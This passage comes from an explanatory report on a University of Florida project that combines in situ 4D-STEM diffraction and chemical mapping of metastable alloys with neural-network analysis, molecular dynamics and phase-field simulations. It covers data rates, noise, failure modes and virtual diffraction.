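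Slow mapping may matter less in tests at room temperature, because atoms hardly migrate in cold metal and the structural changes described earlier involve only small shifts of position. The team could map the elements before and after loading and record only diffraction in between. A hot alloy is different because its atoms can migrate during the test. Gatan's *Automated in-situ spectrum imaging with synchronized stimulus control*, a page from a detector manufacturer, describes EDS, EELS and 4D-STEM measurements of copper oxide at a series of temperatures from 100 to 540 °C. This shows that the measurements can be combined at high temperature, but an alloy under load is harder to study than copper oxide on a heater.

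### How much data a test produces

The example scan given earlier, with 512 by 512 points and patterns of 256 by 256 pixels, fills about 34 gigabytes, so a terabyte holds 29 of them. UF's current detector has a quarter as many pixels but uses four bytes for each instead of two, so a full scan fills about 17 gigabytes and a terabyte holds 58. The detector needs at least one millisecond per pattern, so a scan takes at least 4.4 minutes and filling a terabyte takes more than four hours. University of Florida Nanoscale Research Facility staff suggest copying the files to a USB drive afterwards, but the project needs to analyze the data live.

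Genc and Silverstein put the output of one 4D-STEM session at hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes. UF's statement that experiments produce terabytes is therefore believable for a long session or several short ones. Recording that much data takes hours, so most of the weeks in UF's account must be spent on analysis.

Nearly all of the data comes from diffraction. An ordinary EELS scan stores about a thousand numbers per point, or roughly half a gigabyte for the whole map, while a diffraction pattern of 256 by 256 pixels stores 65,536 numbers per point.

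In *Inference-Sufficient Representations for High-Throughput Measurement*, Dyck, Lupini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 ways of compressing such data without losing any information. Their largest diffraction scan shrank from about 8.6 gigabytes to about a tenth of that size, because three-quarters of its pixels had recorded no electrons. At that ratio, a terabyte would hold nearly 300 of the 34-gigabyte scans. But Dyck and colleagues expect the data from detectors to outgrow storage even with compression, and argue that laboratories will have to decide which information to keep.

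### Speed against noise

A sample being pulled keeps stretching while the microscope scans it. Even at a slow rate of 0.01% per second, it would stretch by another 2.6% during a 4.4-minute scan, so the top and bottom of the map would show the metal at different stages of the test. Researchers can stop the pull during each scan, as long as the metal doesn't keep creeping, or use a faster detector.

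Much faster detectors exist, and *Benchmarking analytical electron ptychography methods for the low-dose imaging of beam-sensitive materials*, a 2025 paper, cites one that records 87,000 patterns per second. In an experiment presented to the Materials Research Society (MRS) in 2025, researchers scanned 256 by 256 points every 1.6 seconds for about ten minutes while they watched metal droplets crystallize. *Divergent Evolution of Slip Banding in Alloys*, a 2024 study of deformed alloys, used a much slower scan, with 10 milliseconds at each point.

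| Measurement | Patterns per second | Time for 512 × 512 points |
|---|---|---|
| Slip-band study | 100 | 44 minutes |
| UF's detector | 1,000 | 4.4 minutes |
| Molecular Foundry camera | 1,500 | 2.9 minutes |
| Metal-droplet experiment | about 41,000 | 6.4 seconds |
| Fastest detector cited above | 87,000 | 3 seconds |

Recording patterns faster makes the measurement noisier because each pattern contains fewer electrons. A beam of 20 picoamperes delivers about 125,000 electrons in a millisecond but only about 1,400 in the time the fastest detector spends on a pattern. When N electrons land in a disc of radius R, the error in the position of its centre is at best about R/(2√N). If 1% of the electrons in a pattern land in a disc with a radius of 0.5 milliradians, the resulting error in strain is about 0.07% at UF's speed and 0.7% at the fastest detector's speed.

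Averaging over several discs would improve both figures. An error of 0.7% would still hide most of the elastic strain in an ordinary metal, but researchers might be able to tell fcc from hcp. They could therefore use a fast scan to see when and where martensite forms, and a slower one, with the load held, to measure the strain around it.

A stronger beam would reduce the noise but could saturate the detector or damage the sample. At 300 kilovolts, beam electrons can knock atoms out of place. The heavy metals in refractory alloys resist this quite well, but light elements and surface atoms are more vulnerable. Each scan of an area adds to the dose, so a test with dozens of scans could create some of the defects it is supposed to measure. Researchers can check for this damage by comparing the scanned area with one the beam hasn't touched.

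### What a thin sample can't show

The thinness of the sample is harder to deal with than beam damage. Dislocations in a thin film soon reach a surface and escape, instead of piling up and tangling as they do in a thick piece. A tiny sample may also contain few places where new dislocations can start, so deforming it can take much more stress. The 812 MPa that Gianola's group measured in a tiny crystal of molybdenum, niobium and titanium is therefore not a reliable estimate of the strength of a large part made of the same alloy.

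The problem is worse for toughness. A thin film can't support much stress through its thickness because its surfaces are free to move. It therefore largely lacks the pull in three directions at a crack tip that helped a brittle phase form in Cook and colleagues' alloy. A film of that alloy might form less of the phase, making the alloy seem tougher than it is. The UF team can use the microscope to learn how a crack tip blunts, but it will need to test larger samples to measure the toughness that the project aims to predict.

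The microscope also images very little metal. A scan of one square micrometre of a film 100 nanometres thick covers a tenth of a cubic micrometre. A cubic millimetre of alloy contains ten billion such volumes, so the team will have to choose carefully which few to scan.

### What high-energy X-rays would add

UF also mentions high-energy X-rays, which can pass through millimetres of metal. Researchers can use them to study an ordinary test bar, where thick metal surrounds the crack and the beam passes through many crystals. *Grain-scale deformation of a high entropy alloy* describes an experiment that measured elastic strain in thousands of individual crystals as the load increased. An electron microscope would usually show only one or a few crystals of that size at a time.

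X-ray experiments usually show less detail within each crystal than electron microscopy does, and they don't provide the nanoscale chemical maps that UF wants. Some come closer to the electron microscope's level of detail. *Observing formation and evolution of dislocation cells during plastic deformation*, a 2024 paper, cites work that used X-ray microscopy to map individual dislocations.

The two methods would work well together because the electron microscope could show how a plate of martensite forms and the composition around it, while X-rays could show how much martensite forms in a full-size sample. The stainless-steel tests at two loading speeds, described earlier, are an example of such X-ray measurements. X-ray work would also fit UF's plan to offer its software at DOE user facilities, several of which produce high-energy X-rays, but UF hasn't said that X-ray experiments are part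 of the first phase.

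## How AI can read diffraction patterns and chemical maps

Some of the analysis that UF wants to speed up requires heavy computing, but people also spend a lot of time choosing settings, checking maps and starting over.

The team has already published software for part of this job. *A Geometry-Guided Feature-Space Framework for Interpretable Unsupervised 4D-STEM Analysis* (Genc, Bolden and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts diffraction patterns into groups. Gianola and Silverstein are co-authors, and the paper credits a numbered Genesis Mission award. This suggests the negotiations with DOE have ended in a grant, although the paper doesn't name the project. The program is the closest thing to a public design for the platform's AI, but the team hasn't said the platform will use it.

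### The conventional analysis

The usual analysis starts with finding the spots. Software slides an image of a single disc across the pattern and marks the best matches, or fits a smooth curve to each bright area. Noise and changes in the sample's thickness or tilt can make both methods less accurate, so a researcher often has to tune the settings for each dataset.

The next step is indexing, which identifies the crystal and orientation that produced each pattern. In template matching, software calculates the patterns, or templates, that each candidate crystal would produce at many orientations, then compares every measured pattern with every template. With a library of 1,000 templates, a scan of 512 by 512 points would need about 262 million comparisons. Each added crystal phase makes the library larger, and the search can find only the crystals the library includes.

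Once the software has located the spots, calculating strain is quick. Researchers choose a region that they believe is unstrained and find the matrix F that would turn its crystal lattice into the lattice at another point. They then split the matrix into two parts:

F = RU

R is a rotation and U is a stretch. The strain is U minus the identity matrix, which represents no deformation. Choosing the reference region is harder than calculating the strain. An alloy under load may have no unstrained region, so the UF team would probably need a scan from before the test.

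For an EDS chemical map, software subtracts the background from each X-ray spectrum, separates overlapping peaks and converts the counts to a composition. The standard conversion is the Cliff–Lorimer formula:

C_A/C_B = k × I_A/I_B

Here C is each element's share by weight, I is its X-ray count, and k corrects for some elements producing more detectable X-rays than others. If k is 1.2 and element A gives twice as many X-rays as element B, the weight ratio is 2.4 and A makes up about 71% of their combined weight. *CALPHAD-informed phase-field modeling of grain boundary microchemistry and precipitation in Al-Zn-Mg-Cu alloys* (2021) applies this method to an aluminium alloy without correcting for X-rays that the sample absorbed. The calculation takes little time compared with collecting the X-rays. In refractory alloys, noisy spectra are easy to misread because the peaks of neighbouring elements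 such as hafnium and tantalum can overlap.

### A neural network that finds the spots

Genc and Silverstein replaced the spot-finding step with a neural network designed to find objects in photographs. The network takes a diffraction pattern and outputs the position of each disc. They started with a version already trained on 330,000 everyday images, then trained it further on 42 real diffraction patterns in which they had marked the discs by hand. They enlarged this set with rotated, flipped and noisier copies.

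The network can place the centre of a disc between two pixels. It draws a box around the disc and, for each side of the box, assigns probabilities to several possible distances. The average of those distances, weighted by their probabilities, gives the side's position, which doesn't have to be a whole number of pixels.

The network needed few examples because it could already detect shapes, and small discs are simple shapes. Genc and Silverstein caution that it works only on small discs like those in the training set. New microscope settings could therefore require marking more examples by hand.

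### Networks trained on simulated patterns

Simulated patterns don't need marking by hand, because the simulation starts from a known crystal. In *A transformer-based model for rapid microstructure inference*, Je, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind AI chatbots, on simulated patterns. Its input is a list of the discs in a pattern, with each disc's brightness, direction and distance from the centre. The network treats the discs rather like words in a sentence and uses the relations between them to predict the crystal's orientation. A second version also predicts the phase.

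The training patterns covered many orientations and sample thicknesses. The researchers removed some weak discs and shifted others at random so that the network would learn to handle imperfect data. The network identified the phase correctly 99.7% of the time on a simulated scan of copper and copper oxide grains, but template matching outperformed it on average on a noisy real scan of copper crystals. The network performed worst when a pattern contained few discs.

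In *4DMulti*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) made their simulated patterns look more like real ones before training. An image-generating network added the background and texture of real patterns, with constraints to keep the spots in place. A second network then learned to recognise each phase however the pattern was rotated. On real scans of nanoparticles made of gold, palladium and three metal oxides, it was right 98.82% of the time.

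That is a strong result on real data, but a metastable alloy would be a harder test. Although gold and palladium share a crystal structure, their atomic spacings differ by about 5%. Regions of one alloy can differ by much less.

### Grouping patterns without labels

Unsupervised methods group similar patterns without labelled examples or a list of candidate crystals, and researchers then work out what each group is. However, similarity is hard to define. A pattern of 128 by 128 pixels contains 16,384 numbers, and with that many, nearly all patterns can seem about equally different.

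One remedy is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each pattern into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the pattern from the list. Genc and colleagues mainly used numbers with a physical meaning instead. After finding the discs with their neural network, they described the shape of the crystal lattice at each point with three spot distances and an angle. These four numbers stay the same when the crystal rotates in the plane of the sample. To describe the rotation, they calculated:

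Ψₙ = (1/N) Σ exp(inφₖ)

N is the number of spots in the innermost ring, φₖ is the direction of spot k, and i is the square root of −1. The size of Ψₙ shows how closely the ring follows n-fold symmetry. Six evenly spaced spots, for example, give a size of 1 for n = 6 and 0 for n = 2. Ψₙ also contains the angle of the pattern. The researchers used n = 2 and n = 6, which gave four numbers, and also included the scan point's two coordinates.

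The software then placed similar points close together and picked out the dense groups. The researchers tried this on an alloy of half titanium and half niobium and got 14 groups. They identified the bcc matrix in two orientations, a form of martensite in four, and hcp precipitates. For the precipitates, the size was 0.76 for n = 6 but only 0.03 for n = 2, as expected for a hexagonal crystal seen end-on.

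The software separated the martensite without a template for it, which is encouraging for work on metastable alloys, although the sample wasn't under load. The researchers had no labelled patterns to check the groups against, so they judged the groups by how distinct they were and whether they fitted known crystals. A six-number version of their description scored 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1 for how dense and well separated the groups are, compared with −0.46 for an autoencoder and −0.61 for raw pixels.

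The autoencoder had learned from only 99 patterns, so this isn't strong evidence against autoencoders in general. Kho, Bridger and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of clustering workflows for automated microstructure segmentation*, found that an autoencoder did better than a more conventional method on diffraction data alone.

The results also depend on how much weight the user gives to rotation and position. A rotation weight of 0.03 was enough to separate matrix regions about 72° apart, but separating two martensite orientations 13° apart required a weight of 0.25. Higher weights also made the software discard more points as noise. For a live test, the team would have to choose these settings in advance or find a reliable way to adjust them automatically.

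### Adding chemistry

Structure and composition can change independently. When part of an alloy turns into martensite under load, its composition stays almost the same, so a chemical map may miss the change while diffraction shows it. Conversely, diffraction may miss the difference between two phases that share a crystal structure. Genc and Silverstein found bcc precipitates about 50 nanometres across inside a bcc titanium-niobium alloy, with a strain of about 1%. If the precipitates differ in composition from the metal around them, a chemical map could help distinguish the two.

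Duran, Kho and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated electron diffraction and energy-dispersive X-ray for automated microstructure analysis*, fused diffraction patterns and EDS spectra recorded at the same time from a thin film of cobalt, iron and silicon. Each point gave 262,144 pixel values and 1,000 X-ray energy channels. The pixel values were also much larger, so diffraction would have dominated the result if the researchers had simply joined the two lists. They rescaled both sets of data to give them equal influence, compressed them to ten numbers per point and sorted the points into six groups.

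The film looked like a random mixture with EDS alone, while diffraction alone made its edges stand out but its interior look almost uniform. The combined data showed a second phase inside the film, with a different atomic arrangement and more iron relative to cobalt, even though the individual spectra contained so few X-rays that they were almost unusable. A beam suited to diffraction also produces few X-rays, so UF's chemical data may be similarly weak but still worth recording alongside the patterns.

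Kho and colleagues later compared methods on the same kind of film and on simulated data for gold with aluminium-copper precipitates. Combined diffraction and EDS data gave the best groups overall. This result supports UF's choice to combine the two measurements, although scores for how distinct the groups are don't prove that the groups are physically right.

Another approach is to predict the chemistry from the diffraction patterns. Kumar and Rakita (2025), in *Prediction of EDS Maps from 4DSTEM Diffraction Patterns Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on both diffraction and chemical measurements. It worked best for elements that were abundant or strongly affected the patterns. Predicting the chemistry could reduce a sample's time under the beam, but it is a poor substitute for measurement when two phases have nearly identical patterns, which is when the UF team would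 most need separate chemical data.

Training data that pair diffraction patterns with chemical maps are still scarce. Hollyer and Stach (2026) released 37,921 electron-microscope images in *STEM-Bank-26*, from 1,499 sessions, about two-thirds of which include EDS or EELS data. The collection centres on images and spectra, so a team training a network on paired diffraction and chemical data will probably have to record much of the data itself. The grouping program that Genc, Gianola and Silverstein published in November uses only diffraction data.

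### Measured speeds

The studies below timed different parts of the analysis on different computers, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

| Task | Patterns | Time | Patterns per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template matching, ordinary processor (Je and colleagues) | 262,144 | 5,173 s | 51 |
| Transformer, ordinary processor (Je and colleagues) | 262,144 | 358 s | 732 |
| Transformer, graphics processor (Je and colleagues) | 262,144 | 53 s | 4,946 |
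| Finding discs, titanium with 80% niobium (Genc and Silverstein) | 16,384 | 135 s | 121 |
| Finding and describing discs, silicon-germanium (Genc and colleagues) | 9,702 | 45 s | 216 |
| Finding discs, titanium with 50% niobium (Genc and colleagues) | 10,000 | 150 s | 67 |

Genc and colleagues give a rate of 150 per second for the last scan, but their total time implies 67 per second. Grouping the patterns took about another ten seconds for each of their two scans.

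The transformer was 98 times faster than template matching when it ran on a graphics processor, and 14 times faster on an ordinary processor. Both methods started with discs that other software had already found. At 216 patterns per second, finding the discs in a scan of this size would take about 20 minutes. Including that step, the total would be about 106 minutes with template matching and 21 with the transformer on a graphics processor, only a fivefold gain.

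UF's detector can record 1,000 patterns per second, while Genc and colleagues processed 67 to 216 per second on a desktop computer. Between 5 and 15 such computers could keep up with the detector, and HiPerGator should easily supply that much computing power. But the published tests used saved files, and a live system would also have to receive and sort the data as they arrived.

In the University of Florida's story, Spearot describes "more real-time interpretation" but doesn't specify how fast it would be. A map that took three minutes would be useful if researchers could hold the load while they waited, but too late if martensite formed within seconds. Other groups have analyzed diffraction data quickly and, in separate work, usefully combined it with chemical data. None of the studies described here did both while a metal was deforming.

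### The Michigan project

Ashley Bucsek's Michigan project, which is closely related to UF's and also on the Department of Energy's July list, uses 3D X-ray diffraction. Researchers rotate a sample in an X-ray beam and record a pattern at each angle. Each crystal, or grain, produces spots at certain angles. Software has to find the spots, work out which ones come from the same grain and calculate where that grain is.

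An electron microscope doesn't need this last step because its beam scans one small area at a time. The Michigan team therefore has a harder reconstruction problem, which may be why its title includes "reconstructions" as well as interpretation. Michigan's title doesn't mention chemistry, which is central to UF's.

Work on faster X-ray analysis began well before the Genesis Mission. *Linking Scientific Instruments and HPC* (2022) describes a typical run that moved about 11.5 gigabytes of data and took about 400 seconds of computing. It also describes a trained neural network finding diffraction peaks on a small computer beside the instrument, the arrangement suggested earlier for HiPerGator. According to the University of Michigan's *Synchrotron in a closet* (2025), engineers there have also made the X-ray technique work in an ordinary laboratory instead of at a particle accelerator.

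Another Genesis Mission effort, SYNAPS-I at Argonne National Laboratory, already turns X-ray diffraction data into images in real time, according to *Radiographic Testing* from ASNT, a professional society for materials testing. *Radiographic Testing* gives only one X-ray instrument as an example, so it doesn't show that the software would also work on UF's electron data.

### Where the analysis can fail

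A network that does well on simulations may do badly on real patterns. Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging 3D polarization dynamics via deep learning 4D-STEM*, trained a network on 103,200 simulated patterns of an electrical material, with a range of thicknesses and tilts. The network's internal representations of simulated and real patterns overlapped by only 51%, which they blamed on surface contamination, beam damage, detector noise and electrons that had lost energy in the sample. Adding a layer that adjusted the real patterns raised the overlap to 91%. This means the network represented the two sets more similarly, but not necessarily that its answers were right.

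More simulations won't necessarily solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on unaltered simulations, adding more brought no steady improvement, and accuracy on real patterns fell with the largest training sets. A better safeguard is to test each network on unseen real patterns. *A benchmark dataset and baseline methods for four-dimensional STEM diffraction patterns* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides 145,000 real patterns and 29,000 simulated ones for such work. The most useful test for UF would be on hand-checked patterns from its own alloys.

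Diffraction patterns from thick samples are harder to interpret because an electron can scatter more than once, which adds spots that belong to no single crystal. Genc and colleagues found a group of patterns whose geometry resembled that of a separate phase along the boundaries between the matrix and the martensite in the titanium-niobium alloy, but they recognised it as an effect of double scattering. An automatic system might have reported a new phase and used the next experiment to investigate it.

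Bending can be just as misleading. In a silicon sample with germanium-rich layers, the software grouped a bent part of the film with the layers. Before finding the discs, the researchers compared the patterns with shifted copies of themselves, which reduces the effects of thickness and tilt. They also used strain maps to check the groups. A germanium map would have been a simpler check, since bending doesn't change the composition.

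Where grains of different phases overlap, software that assigns each point to a single phase will leave one out. Duran and colleagues let each point belong partly to several groups. In one region, the second phase at first seemed to have the same composition as the surrounding film. When they raised the minimum membership for including a point from 0.5 to 0.75, the cobalt signal fell and the iron signal rose, because they had excluded points that contained a lot of the surrounding film. The resulting spectrum was noisier because it came from fewer points.

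Phases missing from the training data are a particular risk for metastable alloys, which can form unexpected structures under load. A network that knows only bcc and hcp would have to classify the brittle omega phase in Cook and colleagues' alloy as one of those two. Running an unsupervised method alongside the network would help, because it could group the unfamiliar patterns separately. However, it might still discard the first traces of a brittle phase as noise, because they would form a very small group.

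An uncertainty score can flag doubtful answers. Zhang and colleagues use normalised entropy, which is usually written as:

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)/ln K

K is the number of candidate phases, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to phase i. H is 0 when the network gives all the probability to one phase and 1 when it divides it equally among all of them. With five candidates, a network that splits the probability evenly between two of them scores 0.43. If it gives one phase 96% and the others 1% each, the score is about 0.14. But the score measures uncertainty only among the listed phases, so a network could give 96% to the wrong phase because the right one wasn't on the list.

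Conventional fitting can catch some of these confident mistakes by simulating the pattern that the network's answer implies and comparing it with the measured one. This won't catch every mistake, because different crystals or orientations can produce nearly the same pattern. In one example from Je and colleagues, the predicted orientation was about 60° from the true one, yet the two simulated patterns looked very similar. The researchers suggest that future networks should give a range of possible orientations with probabilities instead of a single answer.

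Checking every pattern by template matching would cancel the gain in speed, but checking 1% of a scan of 512 by 512 points would take only about 52 seconds at the rate Je and colleagues measured. The UF team could use part of that time to check the patterns with the highest uncertainty, but it should pick the rest at random, because some mistakes may have low uncertainty scores.

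## How simulations are compared with the microscope's measurements

The team hasn't published how it will link its simulations to the microscope data. Based on Spearot's earlier work, a likely method is virtual diffraction, which calculates the diffraction pattern a simulated material would produce so that researchers can compare it directly with a measured one.

### Two kinds of simulation

The University of Florida's list of Spearot's publications includes many molecular dynamics studies and several that use phase-field models. Gu wrote a doctoral thesis on phase-field modelling, worked on alloy design at the aluminium company Alcoa and then led a modelling group at Missouri University of Science and Technology. These backgrounds suggest that Spearot and Gu will run the project's simulations.

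Molecular dynamics follows individual atoms. The program calculates the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours, then applies Newton's second law:

mᵢ d²rᵢ/dt² = −∂U/∂rᵢ

Here mᵢ is the mass of atom i, rᵢ is its position, t is time and U is the total energy of the interactions between atoms. The right-hand side is the force on atom i, which pushes it towards lower energy. Researchers call the rule for calculating U a force field. The program moves every atom a tiny distance, recalculates the forces and repeats.

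Each step has to be much shorter than an atomic vibration. It typically lasts about a femtosecond, so simulating one nanosecond takes a million steps. *X-Ray Studies of Nanoporous Gold* (2017) describes a simulation of typical scale, which followed a cube 61 nanometres wide for one nanosecond. A solid gold cube of that size would contain about 13.5 million atoms.

Phase-field models leave out the atoms. They give each point in the metal a number, φ, which might be 0 in the original crystal and 1 in martensite, with a smooth change across the boundary. The simplest governing equation is:

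∂φ/∂t = −L δE/δφ

E is the total energy of the metal, and δE/δφ shows how E would change if φ rose slightly at that point. φ changes in whichever direction lowers E, and L sets how fast the structure responds. E includes the energy of each crystal structure, the energy of the boundaries and the energy stored in the stretched crystal, so a load can make martensite grow.

These models can cover micrometres of metal and, for slow processes, seconds or hours, but they contain only the structures that researchers put into them. For example, a model with only fcc and hcp regions can't produce an unexpected omega phase, while molecular dynamics might.

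The two methods work well together because molecular dynamics can supply some of the energies that a phase-field model needs. Spearot used both in a 2020 study of twin boundaries in magnesium.

### From atoms to a diffraction pattern

People who run simulations usually identify a crystal structure by examining each atom's neighbours, which an electron microscope can't do in a thick stack of atoms. Virtual diffraction instead adds up the waves that all the atoms would scatter:

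F(K) = Σ fⱼ exp(2πi K·rⱼ)

K specifies a point in the diffraction pattern, rⱼ is the position of atom j, and fⱼ is how strongly that atom scatters the beam. The exponential describes the timing, or phase, of the wave scattered by each atom. The brightness of the pattern at K is proportional to |F|².

For example, in a row of 1,000 identical atoms a distance d apart, all the waves arrive in step at K = 1/d along the row, so F is 1,000f and the brightness is proportional to 1,000,000f². At K = 1/(2d), each wave cancels the next and the pattern is dark. If the row stretches by 1%, the bright spot moves to 1/(1.01d), about 1% closer to the centre. Researchers measure this shift as strain.

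*Virtual diffraction analysis of Ni 010 symmetric tilt grain boundaries* (Coleman, Spearot and Capolungo, 2013) reports calculated electron and X-ray patterns for boundaries between nickel crystals tilted at small and large angles. Researchers in the 1980s had less computing power, so they had to choose beforehand which parts of a pattern to calculate. The newer program covers a fine grid of points and can show unexpected spots, which is useful for an alloy that may change into an unfamiliar structure.

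Coleman, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Performance Improvement and Workflow Development of Virtual Diffraction Calculations*, ran a test with 256,000 nickel atoms and about 9 million grid points, which requires about 2.3 trillion terms. They divided the calculation among many processors. An electron pattern needs only the points near one thin, slightly curved slice of the grid, which avoids much of the calculation. They also compared calculated patterns for alumina with measured ones.

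In 2014, NCSA, a supercomputing centre in Illinois, reported that Coleman and Spearot were looking for partners who could make in situ diffraction measurements. The UF project would give Spearot such partners. The method is still part of LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, according to the program's *compute xrd* manual page. Other researchers have extended the idea to X-ray microscopy, as in *Computing virtual dark-field X-ray microscopy images of complex discrete dislocation structures* (2024).

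The formula assumes that each electron scatters only once. In a film 100 nanometres thick, many electrons scatter several times, which can greatly change the brightness of the spots. The multislice method accounts for this by dividing the simulated sample into thin slices and following the electron wave from one slice to the next. UF would probably need such a method to compare the spots' brightness as well as their position. It would also have to simulate the focused beam of 4D-STEM, whereas Coleman and Spearot's electron patterns represent a broad, parallel beam.

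*Local Structural Signatures of Shear Bands in Metallic Glasses via Electron Nanodiffraction* (Pham, East and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated diffraction patterns for a metallic glass, an alloy whose atoms don't form a crystal. The team bent a zirconium-copper ribbon and scanned the narrow bands where the strain had concentrated. They then used the multislice method to calculate diffraction patterns from a molecular dynamics model stretched by 20%, and analyzed both sets of patterns in the same way.

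One of their measures describes how symmetrically an atom's neighbours surround it. Inside the bands, it fell by 1.6% on the stretched side of the ribbon and 1.9% on the compressed side, compared with 2.6% in the simulation. This agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because outside the bands the measure was 2.33 in the simulation and only 0.95 to 1.0 in the samples. The model also contained 50% copper instead of 64%, and the measure is very sensitive to sample thickness.

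### Fitting a model to the measurements

To fit a model, researchers first simulate the alloy under the same load as the real sample. They calculate the patterns, process them like the measured ones and add up the differences, often with this formula:

χ² = Σ (mₖ − sₖ)²/σₖ²

Here mₖ is a measured value, sₖ is the simulated value and σₖ is the uncertainty of the measurement. The researchers then repeatedly adjust the model's parameters and rerun it until χ² stops falling.

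Li and colleagues' alloy, for example, was 48% hcp at a local strain of 10%. Suppose the uncertainty was 3 percentage points and a phase-field model gave 40%. The mismatch would add (8/3)², or about 7.1, to χ². If the researchers lowered the energy of hcp in the model and the next run gave 52%, the mismatch would add only 1.8. They could then reasonably try an energy two-thirds of the way from the first setting to the second.

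A real model has several parameters, and different changes can have the same effect. Making hcp more stable produces more martensite, but lowering the energy of its boundaries may too. Measurements at several loads help distinguish these two causes. The researchers should also keep some measurements out of the fit, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any data it is fitted to.

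The size of the mismatch doesn't show whether the error lies in the model's energies, the starting structure, or the assumed thickness and tilt of the sample. If the team adjusted an energy to make up for an error in thickness, the model would fit that sample but fail on the next one. One precaution is to determine the thickness and tilt first, using patterns recorded before the test.

Changing a force field to match a single diffraction pattern also changes the simulation's other predictions, including the alloy's stiffness and melting point. It is usually safer to keep the force field the same and try different starting arrangements of atoms.

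### Why several structures can fit one pattern

A detector records the brightness of a pattern but not the phase of F, so it loses part of the information in the scattered waves. Overlapping structures along the beam's path make the pattern more ambiguous. Udofia, Bertin and Stricker (2026) point out in *Inferring Dislocation Microstructures from X-ray Diffraction via Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning* that different arrangements of dislocations can produce similar patterns.

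The diffraction patterns of CrCoNi, the chromium-cobalt-nickel alloy discussed earlier, contain faint extra spots that many researchers have taken as evidence of local chemical order. In *Multiple origins of extra electron diffractions in fcc metals*, Walsh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated the alloy with molecular dynamics and calculated its patterns with the multislice method. The ordinary thermal motion of the atoms closely reproduced the spots in two of the three viewing directions they studied. Stacking faults, surface steps and small permanent distortions of the crystal could also produce similar spots. Other groups had seen some of the spots in pure nickel and copper, which can't have chemical order because they contain only one element.

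In *Diffuse electron scattering reveals kinetic frustration as origin of order*, Foley, Barnett and colleagues (2024), including Spearot, interpret faint scattering from the same alloy as evidence of ordered regions a few nanometres across. The UF team therefore has first-hand experience of specialists disagreeing about what a pattern means, and a closed loop could easily adopt one explanation too early.

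Researchers can use a chemical map to find a region's composition, then discard simulated structures whose composition is clearly different. The map is useful for distinguishing niobium from tantalum, for example, because the two have almost the same atomic spacing and exchanging one for the other hardly moves the diffraction spots.

A chemical map would not settle the argument about CrCoNi, because EDS averages over hundreds of layers of atoms and doesn't show which elements are neighbours. Cooling the sample would be more useful, since it weakens the scattering from thermal motion while leaving any chemical order in place.

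### The gap in time and size

The simulations and the experiment also cover very different amounts of metal and time.

| Method | What it follows | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics (*X-Ray Studies of Nanoporous Gold*) | Atoms | 61 nm cube | 1 nanosecond |
| Dislocation dynamics (Udofia and colleagues) | Dislocation lines | 240 × 480 × 240 nm | 2 microseconds |
| Phase-field model (typical) | Regions of different structure | Micrometres | Up to hours |
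| In situ test (typical) | A real sample | Micrometres wide, 100 nm thick | Minutes to hours |

A molecular dynamics program has to apply a strain rate of 100 million per second to stretch a sample by 10% in one nanosecond. The laboratory rate used as an example earlier, 0.01% per second, is a trillion times slower, so the same stretch takes about 17 minutes.

A real test is slow enough for random vibrations to help atoms past obstacles. A fast simulation leaves too little time for this, so the stress rises until it forces the atoms through. The simulated metal then seems too strong, and it may twin where the real one would slip. In the stainless-steel tests described earlier, even a thousandfold difference in speed greatly changed the amount of martensite, partly through heating. The amount of martensite in a molecular dynamics run therefore poorly predicts the amount seen in the microscope.

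The team could avoid much of this problem by using molecular dynamics for quantities that don't depend on speed, such as the energy of a stacking fault. A phase-field model could then use those energies to simulate the slower test. The result would still depend on the parameter L, which sets how fast the structure responds. The team would probably have to fit L to measurements.

Toughness depends on deformation at a still larger scale. In a thick part, the zone that deforms permanently ahead of a crack extends roughly (1/6π)(K/σ)², where K is now the toughness and σ the strength. For Cook and colleagues' refractory alloy, with a toughness of 96.5 MPa√m and a strength of 939 MPa, that is about 0.56 mm, or about 9,000 times the width of the simulated gold cube. An atomic model can show whether a crack tip emits dislocations or splits the crystal, but it leaves out most of the metal that absorbs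 the energy.

Phase-field models of fracture can cover more of that metal. Two of Spearot's 2025 papers use them, one to study how tiny holes start cracks in iron and the other to study boundaries between grains that differ in toughness. However, researchers must supply the local resistance to cracking as an input.

### Machine-learned force fields

Conventional force fields use fairly simple formulas with adjustable constants. An alloy of four elements has ten kinds of atom pairs, so finding good constants is laborious. A machine-learned force field is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations for small groups of atoms, which are accurate but far too slow for millions of atoms. Walsh and colleagues used a machine-learned force field for CrCoNi. Spearot has helped develop such force fields for ceramics and published a procedure for validating them in 2024. The Department of Energy also funded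 his study of uncertainty in conventional force fields for nickel from 2017 to 2019, according to the University of Florida's *Douglas Spearot*.

For a metastable alloy, even a small error can matter. A common estimate of the stacking-fault energy is:

γ ≈ 2ΔE/A

ΔE is the difference in energy per atom between hcp and fcc, and A is the area per atom in a layer. In CrCoNi, A is about 0.055 square nanometres, so an error of one thousandth of an electronvolt in ΔE changes γ by about 6 millijoules per square metre. For many steels, a γ of around 20 millijoules per square metre is the boundary between a tendency to form martensite and a tendency to twin. An error of three or four thousandths of an electronvolt, which would be respectable for a machine-learned force field, could therefore make the simulation predict the wrong mechanism. Errors common to both structures cancel, so the team should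 check ΔE directly.

Errors usually grow when the simulation leaves the range of the training data. Training a force field on orderly fcc and hcp crystals provides little information about a crack tip, where atoms are much further apart. Researchers can train several versions of the force field, find atomic arrangements for which their predictions differ, then run quantum calculations for those arrangements and add the results to the training data. This method can miss errors that all the versions share.

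### Fast surrogate models

Even with a good force field, a full simulation may take longer than the experiment. A surrogate model is a fast statistical substitute that researchers train beforehand on the results of many such simulations.

*Data-driven analysis of neutron diffraction line profiles* (Tallman, Pokharel and colleagues, 2022), which Spearot co-authored, is the team's closest published example. The researchers simulated 193 networks of dislocations in tantalum, a refractory bcc metal, and calculated the diffraction peaks of each one. They trained a surrogate model on 177 of the networks to estimate dislocation density from the shape of the peaks, then applied it to neutron measurements of 11 real samples compressed by 0.8% to 40%.

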